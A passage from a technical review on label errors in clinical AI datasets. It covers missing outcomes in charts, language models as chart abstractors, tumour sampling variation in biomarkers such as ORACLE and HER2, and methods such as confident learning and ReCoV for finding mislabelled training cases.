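In 32 of the 36 disagreements, the model reported the condition and the physicians did not, so at least 21 of the 25 wrong labels were missed cases. That is a large number compared with the 34 patients the physicians had originally labelled as having the condition.

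### Deaths and recurrences that never reach the chart

Dickerson, McClure and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Automated Abstraction of Longitudinal Breast Oncology Records*, studied 100 breast cancer patients at Stanford and found a documented date of death for fewer than half. The others might have been alive or have died elsewhere. The researchers estimated median survival once assuming that these patients had died at their last visit, and once using the standard method, which treats their fate after that visit as unknown. The two estimates differed by about three years.

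Cause of death also depends on judgement. If a woman with metastatic breast cancer dies of pneumonia, one doctor may name the cancer as the underlying cause and another may not. A developer can avoid this by predicting death from any cause, but the label will then include deaths unrelated to cancer.

Registries also often miss recurrences. Most metastatic breast cancers are recurrences of an earlier cancer, but Dickerson and colleagues note that SEER, the main US cancer registry programme, records initial treatment for metastatic disease only in patients who had it at diagnosis. They make up about 6% of new breast cancer cases. Holmes and colleagues cite an audit of a head and neck cancer registry in which automated flags may have missed up to half of recurrences. A developer who reads an empty field as "no recurrence" will mislabel many patients whose cancer came back.

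### How recording errors change a comparison

Suppose 30% of patients in one group relapse and 15% in another, so the first group has twice the risk. If staff record a share s of true relapses, and wrongly record a relapse in a share f of the patients who had none, a true rate p becomes

recorded rate = s × p + f × (1 − p).

If s is 80% and f is 5%, the recorded rates are 0.8 × 30% + 0.05 × 70% = 27.5% and 0.8 × 15% + 0.05 × 85% = 16.3%. The ratio of the recorded rates is 1.7, compared with 2.0 for the true rates.

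The false relapses cause this fall because they add about four percentage points to each group, which is a larger proportional increase for the group with fewer real relapses. The missed relapses alone would cut the rates to 24% and 12%, and the ratio would still be 2.0.

Errors that differ between the groups can do much more damage. In the table, false relapses stay at 5% in all but the first row, while the share of true relapses that staff record varies.

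| True relapses recorded (first group, second group) | First group's rate | Second group's rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with no false relapses | 30.0% | 15.0% | 2.0 |
| 80%, 80% | 27.5% | 16.3% | 1.7 |
| 50%, 95% | 18.5% | 18.5% | 1.0 |
| 95%, 50% | 32.0% | 11.8% | 2.7 |

The difference between the groups disappears in the third row and is exaggerated in the fourth. Uneven recording can also create a difference where none exists. If 20% of patients relapse at each of two hospitals, and one records 95% of relapses while the other records 50%, their recorded rates will be 23% and 14%. A model that can distinguish the hospitals may then predict a lower risk of relapse for patients at the hospital with poor records.

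Recording quality varies between patients. Flatiron Health's *Fairness by design* tested a language model that extracted breast cancer diagnoses and dates from records. The model's accuracy varied slightly by race, ethnicity and age, and Borfitz reports that the model found a smaller share of true cases among patients aged 75 and over. Cohen suggests that some older patients spend the winter in another state and see a doctor there, so their home records have gaps. A model trained on such labels could underestimate risk in older patients.

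### Language models as abstractors

Language models are attractive because manual abstraction is slow. In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), five surgeons in Korea took seven months to abstract 1,366 breast cancer cases by hand, while two doctors using a model processed 1,734 in 12 days. The manual team collected more variables, so the comparison overstates the model's advantage, but the time saved is still large. Ward, Qian and colleagues (2026) at Flatiron used models to build a dataset of 373,524 patients, described in *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer … Dataset*. *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction* (Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues, 2026) tested five models against a North Carolina hospital registry's entries for 5,939 patients.

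The table shows how well the models performed in these studies and the two introduced earlier. F1 combines the share of true values that a model finds with the share of its answers that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

| Study | Performance of the model | Check on the human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fuchs and colleagues | Best models: F1 about 0.8 for stage and grade; about 55% of dates exactly right, 85% within 30 days | None; registry entries counted as correct |
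| Kang and colleagues (2025) | 90.8% of 900 values right | Surgeons checked 900 values from the manual group and found no errors |
| Ward and colleagues | F1 0.5% to 2.1% below human abstractors | Two abstractions for each test patient |
| Dickerson and colleagues | Best model: 99% agreement on recurrence, 91% on stage | A second oncologist, for drug treatment only |
| Holmes and colleagues | 84.5% to 92.7% right at first; 95.0% to 96.3% after review | One oncologist per dataset, for disagreements only |

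If nobody has checked the human labels, an apparent error by the model may be an error by the abstractor. Holmes and colleagues found 48 disagreements between the model and the human labels across their three tasks. Reviewers attributed 30 to errors in the human labels and 13 to errors by the model, and couldn't settle the other five.

This doesn't mean the model was more accurate than the physicians by the same margin. The reviewers left out the 347 patients on whom the model and the physicians agreed. Reviewing only disagreements can raise a model's measured accuracy but can't expose errors that both made. The reviewers also chose from categories that included "RadOnc-GPT correct", so they apparently knew which answer came from the model, and this may have influenced them.

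Whether a model performs at "human level" also depends on which people it is compared with. Dickerson and colleagues compared lists of each patient's cancer drugs with one oncologist's lists, dividing the number of drugs on both lists by the number on either. A second oncologist scored 0.95, the two best models 0.91 and 0.90, and research coordinators 0.70. When the task was to reconstruct which drugs a patient took together and in what order, the second oncologist scored 0.86, the models 0.77 and 0.73, and the coordinators 0.53. The models therefore did better than the coordinators, who often do this work, but worse than the oncologist. Liu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*, used trained medical students as the human standard for most of their datasets, and say that matching the students does not mean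 matching a specialist.

Dates are still difficult to extract. Fuchs and colleagues gave the models only reports from 60 days before to 365 days after the registry's date of diagnosis, which probably made that date easier to find than it would be in a full chart. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) used the hospital admission date when its extraction system could not recover a specific date. Date accuracy was 77.6% overall and 87.1% for answers with a complete date. Substituting the admission date keeps more patients in the dataset, but it can mislead a model meant to predict complications. If a patient's kidneys failed three days before admission, blood tests from those three days will look like early warnings of a problem she already had.

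Errors in individual charts may matter less when researchers compare large groups. In the Stanford study, median survival was 78.2 months whether the data came from the oncologists or from either of the two best models. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the calculation used the date of the last note for every patient without a recorded death, and that date doesn't depend on who abstracts the chart. In the oncologists' data, the risk of death was 1.86 times as high for hormone receptor-negative cancer as for receptor-positive cancer (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 2.93). The ratios from the models' data were 1.66 and 1.60, with confidence intervals that included 1. The three estimates did not differ significantly from each other, but a researcher who relied on statistical significance would have reported a link between receptor status and risk of death from the oncologists'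 data and none from either model's data.

Most of these studies used models released in 2024 or 2025, and newer models probably make fewer errors when reading charts. But they still can't find an event that isn't in the chart. In a second group of patients, Dickerson and colleagues traced one model error to a recurrence documented only in another hospital's notes, which the model had not received.

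### Checking the labels before training

The most useful check is for two people to abstract the same random sample of charts without seeing each other's answers or the model's. The sample must include cases that look uncontroversial, because shared errors go unnoticed there. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the protocol for a prostate cancer study, sets out a good way to settle disagreements between a model and the human consensus. A third reviewer, who sees neither answer, assigns a value from the source documents. The team then classifies each discrepancy as an ambiguous source, an annotator's error or an extraction error. Rewriting the model's instructions can fix only extraction errors, and ambiguous sources limit how accurate any abstractor can be.

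The number of events in the sample matters more than the number of charts. If staff really record 80% of relapses, a sample with 30 relapses gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 94%, and one with 200 gives 74% to 86%. A developer who suspects that hospitals differ needs enough events from each. She can then estimate the true relapse rate by rearranging the earlier formula:

true rate = (recorded rate − f) / (s − f).

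For the first group, the formula gives (27.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 30%. It corrects a group's rate but can't identify which patients are mislabelled. Methods for finding mislabelled survival data address that separate problem.

Two abstractors reading the same incomplete chart will both miss a death that happened elsewhere, so the developer also needs outside data. Linking patients to a death registry would have reduced the uncertainty about survival in the Stanford study. Linking them to a cancer registry can fill in diagnoses and first treatments, but helps less with recurrences. Fuchs and colleagues also note that research-ready data from a US state registry can take up to three years to arrive. A developer should therefore record the date through which each source is complete and avoid treating patients as event-free after that date.

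Simple automated checks can catch other mistakes. Flatiron Health compares its data with the work of expert abstractors, searches for implausible or inconsistent values, and tries to reproduce known results. The search would catch a death dated before the patient's last clinic visit, but it would miss a plausible and consistent error, such as a relapse dated one visit late.

Abstractors need a written definition of each outcome that specifies which evidence counts. For prostate cancer, Holmes and colleagues counted a recurrence if PSA rose 2 ng/mL above its lowest level after treatment, if imaging or a biopsy confirmed that the cancer had returned or spread, or if a clinician judged a PSA rise serious enough to act on. The last criterion includes patients whom a strict threshold would miss, but makes the label depend on how readily each doctor intervenes.

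The definition must also specify which date to use. A patient might have a scan on 3 March that a radiologist reports on 5 March. Her oncologist might then confirm progression at a clinic visit on 14 March and start her on a new drug on 28 March. An abstractor could defend any of the four as the date of progression. If one hospital uses the first and another uses the last, their results will differ by 25 days for patients whose cancers grew at the same rate.

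## Sampling a tumour that varies from place to place

Sampling bias can make a label wrong even when the records are accurate and the experts agree. A needle biopsy from one site typically captures less than 1% of the main tumour, as Biswas, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Prospective validation of ORACLE, a clonal expression biomarker associated with survival*.

### How the regions come to differ

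A tumour starts from one cell, whose descendants pick up new mutations as they divide. Every cancer cell inherits the earliest mutations, but a later one exists only in the branch descended from the cell where it arose, called a subclone. Most mutations make no difference, but some help a cell survive or divide faster, and its descendants then crowd out their neighbours. This is natural selection, and its results depend on local conditions. *Phylogenetic and phylodynamic approaches to understanding the evolution of non-small cell lung cancer* lists pressures that include competition for space and nutrients, and attack by the immune system, which some cells escape. Cells with identical DNA can also switch on different genes in different surroundings.

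Much of the evidence comes from TRACERx, a British study that samples several parts of each lung tumour and then follows the patients. *The evolution of lung cancer and impact of subclonal selection in TRACERx* covers the first 421 patients, from 19 hospital sites. On average, a tumour had 4.2 cancer-driving mutations in all of its cancer cells and another 2.8 in only some of them.

One biopsy often can't distinguish mutations present throughout the tumour from subclonal ones, which only some of its cancer cells carry. A subclone can take over a whole region, so that every cancer cell there carries a mutation that is absent a centimetre away. *Genetic Clonality as the Hallmark Driving Evolution of Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* cites a TRACERx finding that 76% of subclonal mutations would have appeared to be present throughout the tumour if doctors had biopsied a single site.

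In three of the 421 patients, pathologists had diagnosed a single tumour, but two or three unrelated cancers had grown into each other. In each of these patients, one of the cancers carried a KRAS mutation that a drug can target, and at least one other did not. Whether a biopsy detected the mutation could therefore depend on which cancer the needle sampled, even if the laboratory reported accurately on the tissue it received.

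### Two biopsies of the same tumour

Suppose a test would read 60% of a tumour as high risk and 40% as low risk. If two doctors each take one biopsy from a random place, the chance that their results differ is

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%.

The chance that two random biopsies from the same tumour get different labels is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the tumour that reads as high risk. The same formula gives the chance that two readers disagree about a borderline slide, but here the labels can differ even when every biopsy is read correctly. If two research teams each took one biopsy from each of the same hundred patients, and p was 0.4 or 0.6 in every tumour, they would expect to record different labels for 48 patients.

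The calculation assumes that the two sites are independent. Neighbouring tissue tends to be alike, so two cores from the same spot will give matching results more often, which can make a test look more repeatable than it is.

The right label for this patient is also unclear. She could count as high risk if most of her tumour is high risk, or if any of it is. A tumour that is 10% high risk would count only under the second rule. Only patients' outcomes can show which rule is better.

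### How ORACLE's developers chose its genes

A gene expression signature measures how active certain genes are in a tumour sample and combines the measurements into a risk score. Researchers have proposed many signatures for lung adenocarcinoma, a common type of lung cancer. Surgeons operate on stage I disease hoping to cure it, but about 15% of patients die within five years. A reliable score might identify those who need chemotherapy in addition to surgery. None of the early signatures entered routine use, partly because their results did not hold up in new patients. Small studies are one cause, and sampling bias may be another.

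In 2019 Biswas, Birkbak and colleagues measured this bias in *A Clonal Expression Biomarker Associates With Lung Cancer Mortality*. They applied existing signatures to 89 samples from different regions of 28 patients' tumours, treating each sample as if it were the patient's only biopsy. One signature rated some regions high risk and others low risk in 12 of the 28 tumours (43%), and another did so in 8 (29%).

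They then looked for genes whose activity differs between patients but is steady within a tumour. To measure variation within tumours, they calculated each gene's standard deviation across the regions of each tumour and took the median over all tumours. To measure variation between patients, they picked one region per patient at random, calculated each gene's standard deviation across patients, and averaged the results of ten repeats. They then split both measures at their means, which gave four groups of genes.

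The researchers drew 20 genes at random from one group, built a signature from them using data from 469 patients in a public database, and checked whether the signature was linked to survival in four other sets of patients. They did this 1,000 times for each group to see which group was most useful.

| Variation between patients | Variation within a tumour | Genes | Random signatures linked to survival in all four sets |
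|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 798 | 0% |
| Low | Low | 9,642 | 0.7% |
| High | High | 4,766 | 7.3% |
| High | Low | 1,080 | 56% |

Steadiness alone is not enough, since genes that vary little anywhere can't separate one patient from another. Even genes that do separate patients may be irrelevant to survival. The 500 most variable genes grouped every region with the others from its own tumour, but these groupings had no link to survival. The last group of genes may also have succeeded because many of them are involved in cell division, and fast-dividing cancers tend to be more dangerous wherever the biopsy is taken.

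The team built its own signature, ORACLE (Outcome Risk Associated Clonal Lung Expression), in five steps:

1. They started with 19,024 genes and dropped the less active half, which are harder to measure, leaving 9,512.
2. They kept the 2,023 whose activity was linked to survival at p < 0.05. (Chance alone would let about 476 of 9,512 irrelevant genes through.)
3. They kept the 176 that varied a lot between patients and little within a tumour.
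4. They ranked these by how well each one grouped regions from the same tumour, and kept the best 90.
5. They fitted a lasso regression, which predicts survival while setting the weights of less useful genes to zero. It left 23 genes.

The ORACLE score is the sum of each gene's activity multiplied by its weight, and a sample scoring above 10.199 is high risk. Samples from the same tumour fell into different risk groups in only 3 of the 28 tumours (11%). But the team had used those same tumours to find genes with steady activity within a tumour, so the figure was likely to be higher in new patients.

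### The 2025 validation

By 2025 the researchers had 450 regions from 184 patients with lung adenocarcinoma. They used all of these for exploratory analyses, but excluded patients from the earlier study when testing ORACLE. That left 158 patients, 122 of whom had samples from at least two regions. ORACLE gave mixed results in 23 of the 122 (19%).

| Measure | ORACLE | Six other signatures |
|---|---|---|
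| Tumours with both high-risk and low-risk regions | 19% | 25–44% |
| How well regions group by tumour (higher is better) | 0.76 | 0.22–0.77 |
| Variation of the signature's genes within a tumour | 0.36 | 0.49–1.3 |
| Biopsies needed for a stable score | 1.3 | 1.6–2.8 |

The comparison of mixed tumours somewhat favours ORACLE. Biswas and colleagues report that it rated 60% of tumours low risk in every region and 21% high risk in every region, whereas each of the other signatures split its consistent tumours much more evenly between low and high risk. A cut-off that divides patients evenly usually has more tumours close to it, and those tumours are likely to have regions on both sides. The other three measures don't use the cut-off, though, and ORACLE came first on two and a close second on the third, so its advantage is probably real.

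The estimate of biopsies needed comes from splitting the variation in two. If σ_w² is the average variance within tumours, σ_b² is the variance between them, and a doctor averages k biopsies, the share of variation that comes from sampling is

(σ_w² / k) / (σ_w² / k + σ_b²).

If the variance within tumours is a quarter of the variance between them, sampling accounts for 20% of the total variance with one biopsy, 11% with two and 6% with four. The researchers calculated how many biopsies would bring this share below a preset limit. The result for ORACLE was 1.3, which means two biopsies in practice. Three of its rivals also need two.

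ORACLE was also linked to survival. Patients whose tumours it rated high risk throughout died at 2.2 times the rate of those whose tumours it rated low risk throughout (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.9). The link remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, smoking, stage, grade and treatment after surgery. When they imitated ordinary practice by picking one region per patient at random, the link was statistically significant in all 1,000 repeats.

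That simulation is encouraging for the group as a whole, but a score can predict survival across 158 people even if many of them would get a different label from a different biopsy. Among the 23 patients with mixed tumours, the label depended on which region the laboratory tested, and the death rate was 2.5 times that of the low-risk group (1.3 to 4.9). These patients fared about as badly as those whose tumours were high risk throughout. This suggests that a low-risk biopsy from a mixed tumour is falsely reassuring, although 23 patients are too few to confirm it.

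Mixed tumours are probably also under-counted. The survival analysis included 36 patients with only one sampled region, who all counted as consistent because there was no second region to compare.

The results for stage I, where doctors most need help, come from 70 patients, nine of whom were high risk throughout. Their death rate was 5.5 times that of the low-risk group, with a confidence interval from 1.8 to 16.4. ORACLE's AUC for survival was 0.726, almost the same as the best competing signature's 0.715. For disease-free survival, which counts relapses as well as deaths, ORACLE ranked fifth of the seven signatures in stage I. Across all stages, its link to disease-free survival was no longer significant after adjustment.

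The validation was also only partly independent. The patients were new, but they came from the study that had produced ORACLE, and several of the researchers are named as inventors on a related patent application. A further analysis used stage I patients from four outside datasets, but the team had already tested ORACLE on those datasets in 2019. The TRACERx samples came from surgically removed tumours and were processed in a research laboratory, so nobody yet knows how ORACLE performs on ordinary needle biopsies. Biswas and colleagues say a clinical-grade test still has to be developed, and propose a randomised trial to find out whether treating high-risk patients differently helps them.

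### Uneven staining and disagreement between pathologists

Variation within a tumour may also make a slide harder to read. *Artificial Intelligence Model's assessment of intra-sample heterogeneity of HER2 IHC* reports a study in which 34 pathologists in a Brazilian hospital network scored digital slides of 126 breast cancers for HER2, then scored the same images again a month later. Median agreement was 67.65% between pathologists and 67.68% between pathologists' own first and second scores. Agreement between pathologists exceeded 85% on only a quarter of the samples.

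Agreement was lower on samples with more uneven staining. A plausible explanation is that the score on a patchy slide depends on which areas the pathologist notices and how she combines them, and she may do this differently a month later. Sampling bias can't explain the lower agreement, because everyone saw the same tissue.

However, the study measured unevenness with an AI tool, AIM-HER2, which estimated how scores varied across each slide. If a slide had uniformly faint staining on the border between 0 and 1+, tiny fluctuations could lead the tool to score some patches 0 and others 1+, so the slide would count as uneven. Pathologists would also disagree about it because it is borderline. The study would then find a link between unevenness and disagreement even if the staining was uniform.

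The tool's scores can't be assumed correct either, since its median agreement with the pathologists was 60.8%, and another tool might rank the slides differently. *Agreement across 10 artificial intelligence models in assessing human epidermal growth factor receptor 2* found that AI models often disagreed about HER2, mainly because they interpreted the staining differently. *Analysis of pathologists' intraobserver, interobserver and AI agreement in breast cancer* (Ferrari, 2025) reported the same link in 100 samples, but it was an earlier version of the Brazilian study and used the same tool, so it doesn't resolve the doubt about the tool. A better test would measure the stain's darkness directly in each part of the slide, without sorting it into HER2 categories.

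The tool could still be useful for choosing which slides need a second reader, because that only requires it to predict disagreement, whether the cause is patchy or borderline staining.

### One label for a mixed slide

Developers face the same problem inside a single slide. A scanned slide is too large for most models to process at once. *Artificial intelligence and digital pathology* (Sobhani, Robinson and colleagues, 2021) mentions one file of about 474 megabytes and describes methods that cut slides into patches, for example 512 pixels square. However, the pathologist's grade applies to the whole slide.

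Suppose a prostate biopsy yields 1,000 tiles, of which 700 are benign, 180 show Gleason pattern 4 and 120 show pattern 3. Its grade is 4+3, which is grade group 3. Copying that label to every tile trains the model to classify the 700 benign tiles as cancer. The label doesn't suit the cancerous tiles either, because grade group 3 describes the mix of patterns across the biopsy. A biopsy with 120 tiles of pattern 4 and 180 of pattern 3 would be grade group 2, so near-identical tiles from the two biopsies would carry different labels.

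The usual solution is multiple-instance learning, which attaches the label to the whole set of tiles. To detect cancer, a model can score every tile and use the highest score for the slide, since one cancerous tile is enough to make the slide cancerous. That rule fails for grading, which depends on proportions. Many models therefore use a weighted average,

z = Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ,

where hᵢ is a numerical summary of tile i and aᵢ is the weight the model gives it. The weights add up to 1, and the model predicts the grade from z.

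Training adjusts the weights only to get the slide's grade right, so a model can reach the right grade while giving most weight to the wrong tiles. Testing it against more slide-level grades won't reveal this. If a developer wants to show doctors a map of where the high-grade cancer is, she needs at least some test slides on which pathologists have marked the regions.

Molecular labels can also depend on which part of a tumour is sampled. *Molecular portraits of colorectal cancer morphological regions* found that gene signatures may predict a worse outcome when applied to parts of a bowel tumour than when applied to the whole. A developer who labels an image of one part with the whole tumour's result may therefore be training a model on a label that doesn't fit that part.

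Having several samples per patient also makes it easy to overestimate a model's accuracy. If one region of a tumour is in the training set and another is in the test set, the model can score well by recognising the tumour, which the 500 fingerprint genes would allow. All of a patient's samples should go into the same set.

### Comparing the remedies

Taking more biopsies can make a large difference. In *Overcoming intratumoural heterogeneity for reproducible molecular risk stratification*, a model for advanced kidney cancer barely beat chance with one sample per tumour. It did better with two and predicted well with all the samples, a median of four per tumour. The smaller the important part of the tumour is, the more biopsies are needed to find it. The table gives the chance that every biopsy misses that part, assuming the sites are random and independent.

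| Share of the tumour | 1 biopsy | 2 biopsies | 4 biopsies | 8 biopsies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 16% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 22% | 78% | 60% | 37% | 13% |
| 5% | 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% |

The middle row resembles a case in *Heterogeneity of amplification of HER2, EGFR, CCND1 and MYC in gastric cancer*, where only two of nine regions of a tumour had extra copies of the MYC gene. The study supports existing guidance to take six to eight biopsies from different parts of a stomach cancer. Doctors can do that in the stomach with an endoscope, but each extra needle biopsy of a lung adds a risk of bleeding or a collapsed lung.

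The size of a biopsy also affects how reliable its result is. *Refining PD-1/PD-L1 assessment for biomarker-guided immunotherapy* reports that up to 35% of biopsies smaller than 2 mm may give the wrong PD-L1 result, compared with 10% when the threshold is 5 mm.

Doctors who take extra biopsies also need a rule for combining the results. If two doctors each take three biopsies from the tumour that is 60% high risk and go with the majority, they will still disagree 46% of the time, barely less than the 48% for single biopsies. Calling the tumour high risk if any biopsy is high risk would reduce their disagreement to 12%, but patients with more biopsies would then be more likely to get that label, as already happens with HER2-low. Laboratories can save money by mixing the samples and running one test, but this may dilute a small, dangerous subclone so much that the test misses it.

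Region-level labels handle slides with mixed tissue, because each part of the image is labelled separately, but they can't make up for tissue that the biopsy needle missed. They also take a lot of expert time, and pathologists disagree about boundaries as well as grades. A reasonable compromise is to train mostly on slide-level labels and keep region-level labelling for a smaller test set.

Stable markers need only one biopsy and fit easily into existing practice. The approach seems to work beyond lung adenocarcinoma. *Clonal gene signatures predict prognosis in mesothelioma and lung adenocarcinoma* applied it to three regions from each of 26 patients with mesothelioma, and found 29 genes that predicted survival in two other sets of patients. But the approach works only when the developer can choose the marker. A prognostic score can use any genes that predict survival, whereas a drug that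 attaches to HER2 needs HER2 to be present, so a more stable gene cannot replace it as the marker. Stable markers may also miss a small subclone that determines the outcome. Even ORACLE's scores were higher in regions that had seeded metastases than in regions that had not, so the site of the biopsy still matters somewhat.

The easiest improvement is to report a range or a breakdown instead of one category. According to *HER2-Low Breast Cancer*, commercial AI tools already calculate the percentage of cells in each HER2 category before they assign an overall score. Reporting those percentages would show which 1+ tumours are close to the 10% cut-off, and so more likely to get a different score from another biopsy.

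A risk score from a single biopsy can come with a similar warning if earlier multi-region studies show how much the score usually varies within a tumour. If ORACLE scores typically varied between regions of a tumour with a standard deviation of 0.2, a patient whose biopsy scored 10.0, below the cut-off of 10.199, would have roughly a 24% chance of scoring above it on a second biopsy from elsewhere in the tumour. For a patient who scored 9.5, the chance would be under 1%. Both would appear in a database as "low risk", but an oncologist would have good reason to ask for another sample from the first patient.

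## Finding mislabelled cases and training despite them

A large training set will contain wrong labels however carefully people read, record and sample, and experts rarely have time to check every case again. A developer can search for labels that are probably wrong, or change the training so that wrong labels do less damage. Both approaches rely on a neural network's tendency to fit correct labels before wrong ones.

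### Common patterns first, wrong labels later

Suppose 1,000 slides show the same obvious pattern of cancer, but only 900 carry a cancer label and the other 100 carry a benign one. The network gives each slide a probability q of cancer. Under the usual cross-entropy penalty, each slide labelled cancer pushes the network's score up with a force of 1 − q, and each slide labelled benign pushes it down with a force of q. The net push on the shared pattern is

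900(1 − q) − 100q.

At the start q is about 0.5 and the net push is 400 towards cancer, so the network quickly learns that this pattern means cancer. The push falls to zero when q reaches 0.9.

A network that could use only the shared pattern would stop there, but a large network can also use details unique to one slide, such as a fold in the tissue. At this point each mislabelled slide pushes with a force of 0.9 and each correctly labelled one with 0.1, so further training mostly fits the mislabelled slides one by one. This memorisation tends to make the network worse on new patients.

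Li and colleagues tracked a network's uncertainty about images of moles during training. Early on, its uncertainty was about the same for correctly labelled and mislabelled images. It then fell steadily for the correctly labelled images and stayed high for the mislabelled ones. In *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2022), a network's accuracy on everyday photographs fell from 73.6% to 64.1% when 30% of its training labels were wrong.

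Stopping training early limits how many wrong labels the network memorises. However, a rare tumour subtype supplies few slides and so contributes little to the overall gradient. The network therefore learns the subtype late, as it does mislabelled cases, and may never learn it if training stops early.

### The noise transition matrix

Each entry of a noise transition matrix is

T_jk = P(recorded label k | true class j).

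Here is one for 1,000 slides, half of them cancerous.

| True state | Recorded as benign | Recorded as cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign (500 slides) | 95% (475) | 5% (25) |
| Cancer (500 slides) | 15% (75) | 85% (425) |

The overall noise rate is 10%, but three quarters of the errors are missed cancers.

A developer who knows the matrix can use it in training to convert the model's prediction of the true state into a prediction of the recorded label. Suppose 85% of cancers and 5% of benign cases are recorded as cancer. If the model gives an 80% chance of cancer, the chance of a recorded cancer is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 69%. Even if the model gives a 100% chance of cancer, the predicted chance of a benign label is 15%. The loss on a slide labelled benign is then −ln 0.15, or about 1.9, whereas in ordinary training it would grow without limit as the predicted chance of cancer approached 100%.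 Training therefore pushes the network much less strongly to memorise a mislabelled slide.

The matrix does not account for the higher risk of error in borderline cases. The developer must also estimate its values, either from a sample relabelled by experts or from the noisy labels.

### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published the best-known way of estimating them, confident learning, in 2021. It also produces a list of suspect cases.

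1. Split the slides into five groups, called folds. Train a model on four and predict the fifth, then rotate until every slide has a prediction from a model that never saw its label. This is cross-validation.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the slides that carry its label. The average becomes the threshold for that class.
3. For each slide, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable. If there are none, leave the slide out of the count.
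4. Count the slides in a table of recorded label against the class found in step 3. After rescaling to match the number of slides with each label, the table gives an estimate of the transition matrix.
5. Flag the slides whose recorded label differs from the class found in step 3.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.75 for benign and 0.80 for cancer. A slide labelled benign goes on the list if its predicted probability of cancer is 0.85 but not if it is 0.60, even though the model gives cancer the higher probability in both cases.

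Confident learning flags cases cautiously, so most of its flags are right but it misses many errors. Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in several sets of medical images in *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026). On chest X-rays, confident learning found 42% of the flipped labels, and 94% of its flags were correct. Their method, ALED, found 85%, and 84% of its flags were correct. ALED fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class's features from the network's last hidden layer, then flags a case if its features are more than twice as likely under the other class as under its labelled one.

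On a set of breast images with 546 training examples, about as small as many cancer datasets, confident learning found none of the flipped labels and ALED found 7%.

### Following the loss

Other detectors follow each case through training. A case's loss is −ln of the probability that the network gives to its recorded label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3. O2U-Net, a method from 2019, uses the loss as follows:

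1. Train a network on all the cases.
2. Sharply raise the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), which knocks the network out of what it has memorised. Then lower the rate gradually so that the network memorises again, and repeat the cycle several times.
3. After each pass through the data, record every case's loss minus the average loss.
4. Average these values for each case, remove the cases with the highest, and train a new network on the rest.

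A mislabelled case has a high loss whenever the network no longer predicts its assigned label, but a correctly labelled case that is hard to recognise also has a high loss.

Li and colleagues try to separate the two with a score called the signed entropy integral (SEI). Entropy measures how unsure a prediction is:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

The entropy is 0 when the network is certain and 0.69 when it is split evenly between two classes. After each pass, SEI adds the entropy if the network's preferred class matches the label and subtracts it if not. A hard but correctly labelled case gets negative values at first and positive ones later, while a mislabelled case usually stays negative. The researchers set the cut-off by giving some random cases a made-up label that fits no case and taking the average score of those cases.

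### Making the training more tolerant

Developers can also leave the labels alone and discourage memorisation directly. Hibi, Zhu and Tyrrell (2023), in *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?*, added a second term to the usual penalty:

total penalty = cross-entropy + α Σ KL(f(x′) ‖ f(x″)).

Here x′ and x″ are two altered copies of one image, for instance one flipped sideways and one upside down, and f gives the network's prediction. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two predictions are, and α sets the weight given to that difference. If the network gives a 90% probability of pneumonia for one copy and 60% for the other, the divergence is 0.23. It is zero if the predictions match.

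The extra term does not use the label. It penalises a network for relying on details that change when the image is flipped, including many it would use to memorise a single case. With up to a quarter of the labels wrong, the ordinary network had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.79, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 with the extra term. The test used children's chest X-rays. Flipping should suit tissue slides better because, unlike X-rays, they have no right way up.

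### What the PANDA teams removed

Several leading teams in the PANDA prostate competition treated label noise as a central problem. Bulten and colleagues report that these teams trained a model, then excluded or relabelled slides whose recorded grade was far from the model's prediction. They typically repeated this, cleaning the data more aggressively as the model improved.

The winners published a list of the slides worth keeping, which other researchers now use. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues, 2026) used it to drop 603 of the 10,616 slides (5.7%), then drew its test set from the rest, which probably made the test easier.

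The list can't include every mislabelled slide. In the earlier comparison with a panel, 28% of grades taken from Dutch pathology reports were wrong. At that rate, about 1,400 of the 5,160 Dutch training slides would be mislabelled, more than twice the number on the list. Most of those labels are probably off by one grade group, which is too small an error for this method to detect.

### ReCoV

In cross-validation, a model often does much worse on one fold than on the others. Chen, Ramanathan and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting noisy labels with repeated cross-validations*, suggest that this fold may contain more wrong labels, though researchers usually attribute the difference to chance. Their method, ReCoV, splits the data at random, records which cases are in the worst fold, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Mislabelled cases should appear in the worst fold more often than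 others. A faster version, fastReCoV, keeps a running score for each case and deliberately groups suspected mislabelled cases together.

Chen and colleagues compared fastReCoV with the PANDA winners' approach of deleting slides whose labels are far from a model's prediction. The table gives the quadratic kappa of a model retrained after deleting slides by each method.

| Training slides deleted | First test set (844 slides) | Second test set (4,675 slides) |
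|---|---|---|
| None | 0.886 | 0.866 |
| Random slides | 0.880 | 0.845 |
| Slides far from the model's prediction | 0.898 | 0.836 |
| Slides flagged by fastReCoV | 0.908 | 0.874 |

Deleting slides whose labels were far from the prediction improved results on the first test set but worsened them on the second. However, deleting slides at random also lowered the second result by 0.021, so fastReCoV's gain of 0.008 on that set could easily be due to chance.

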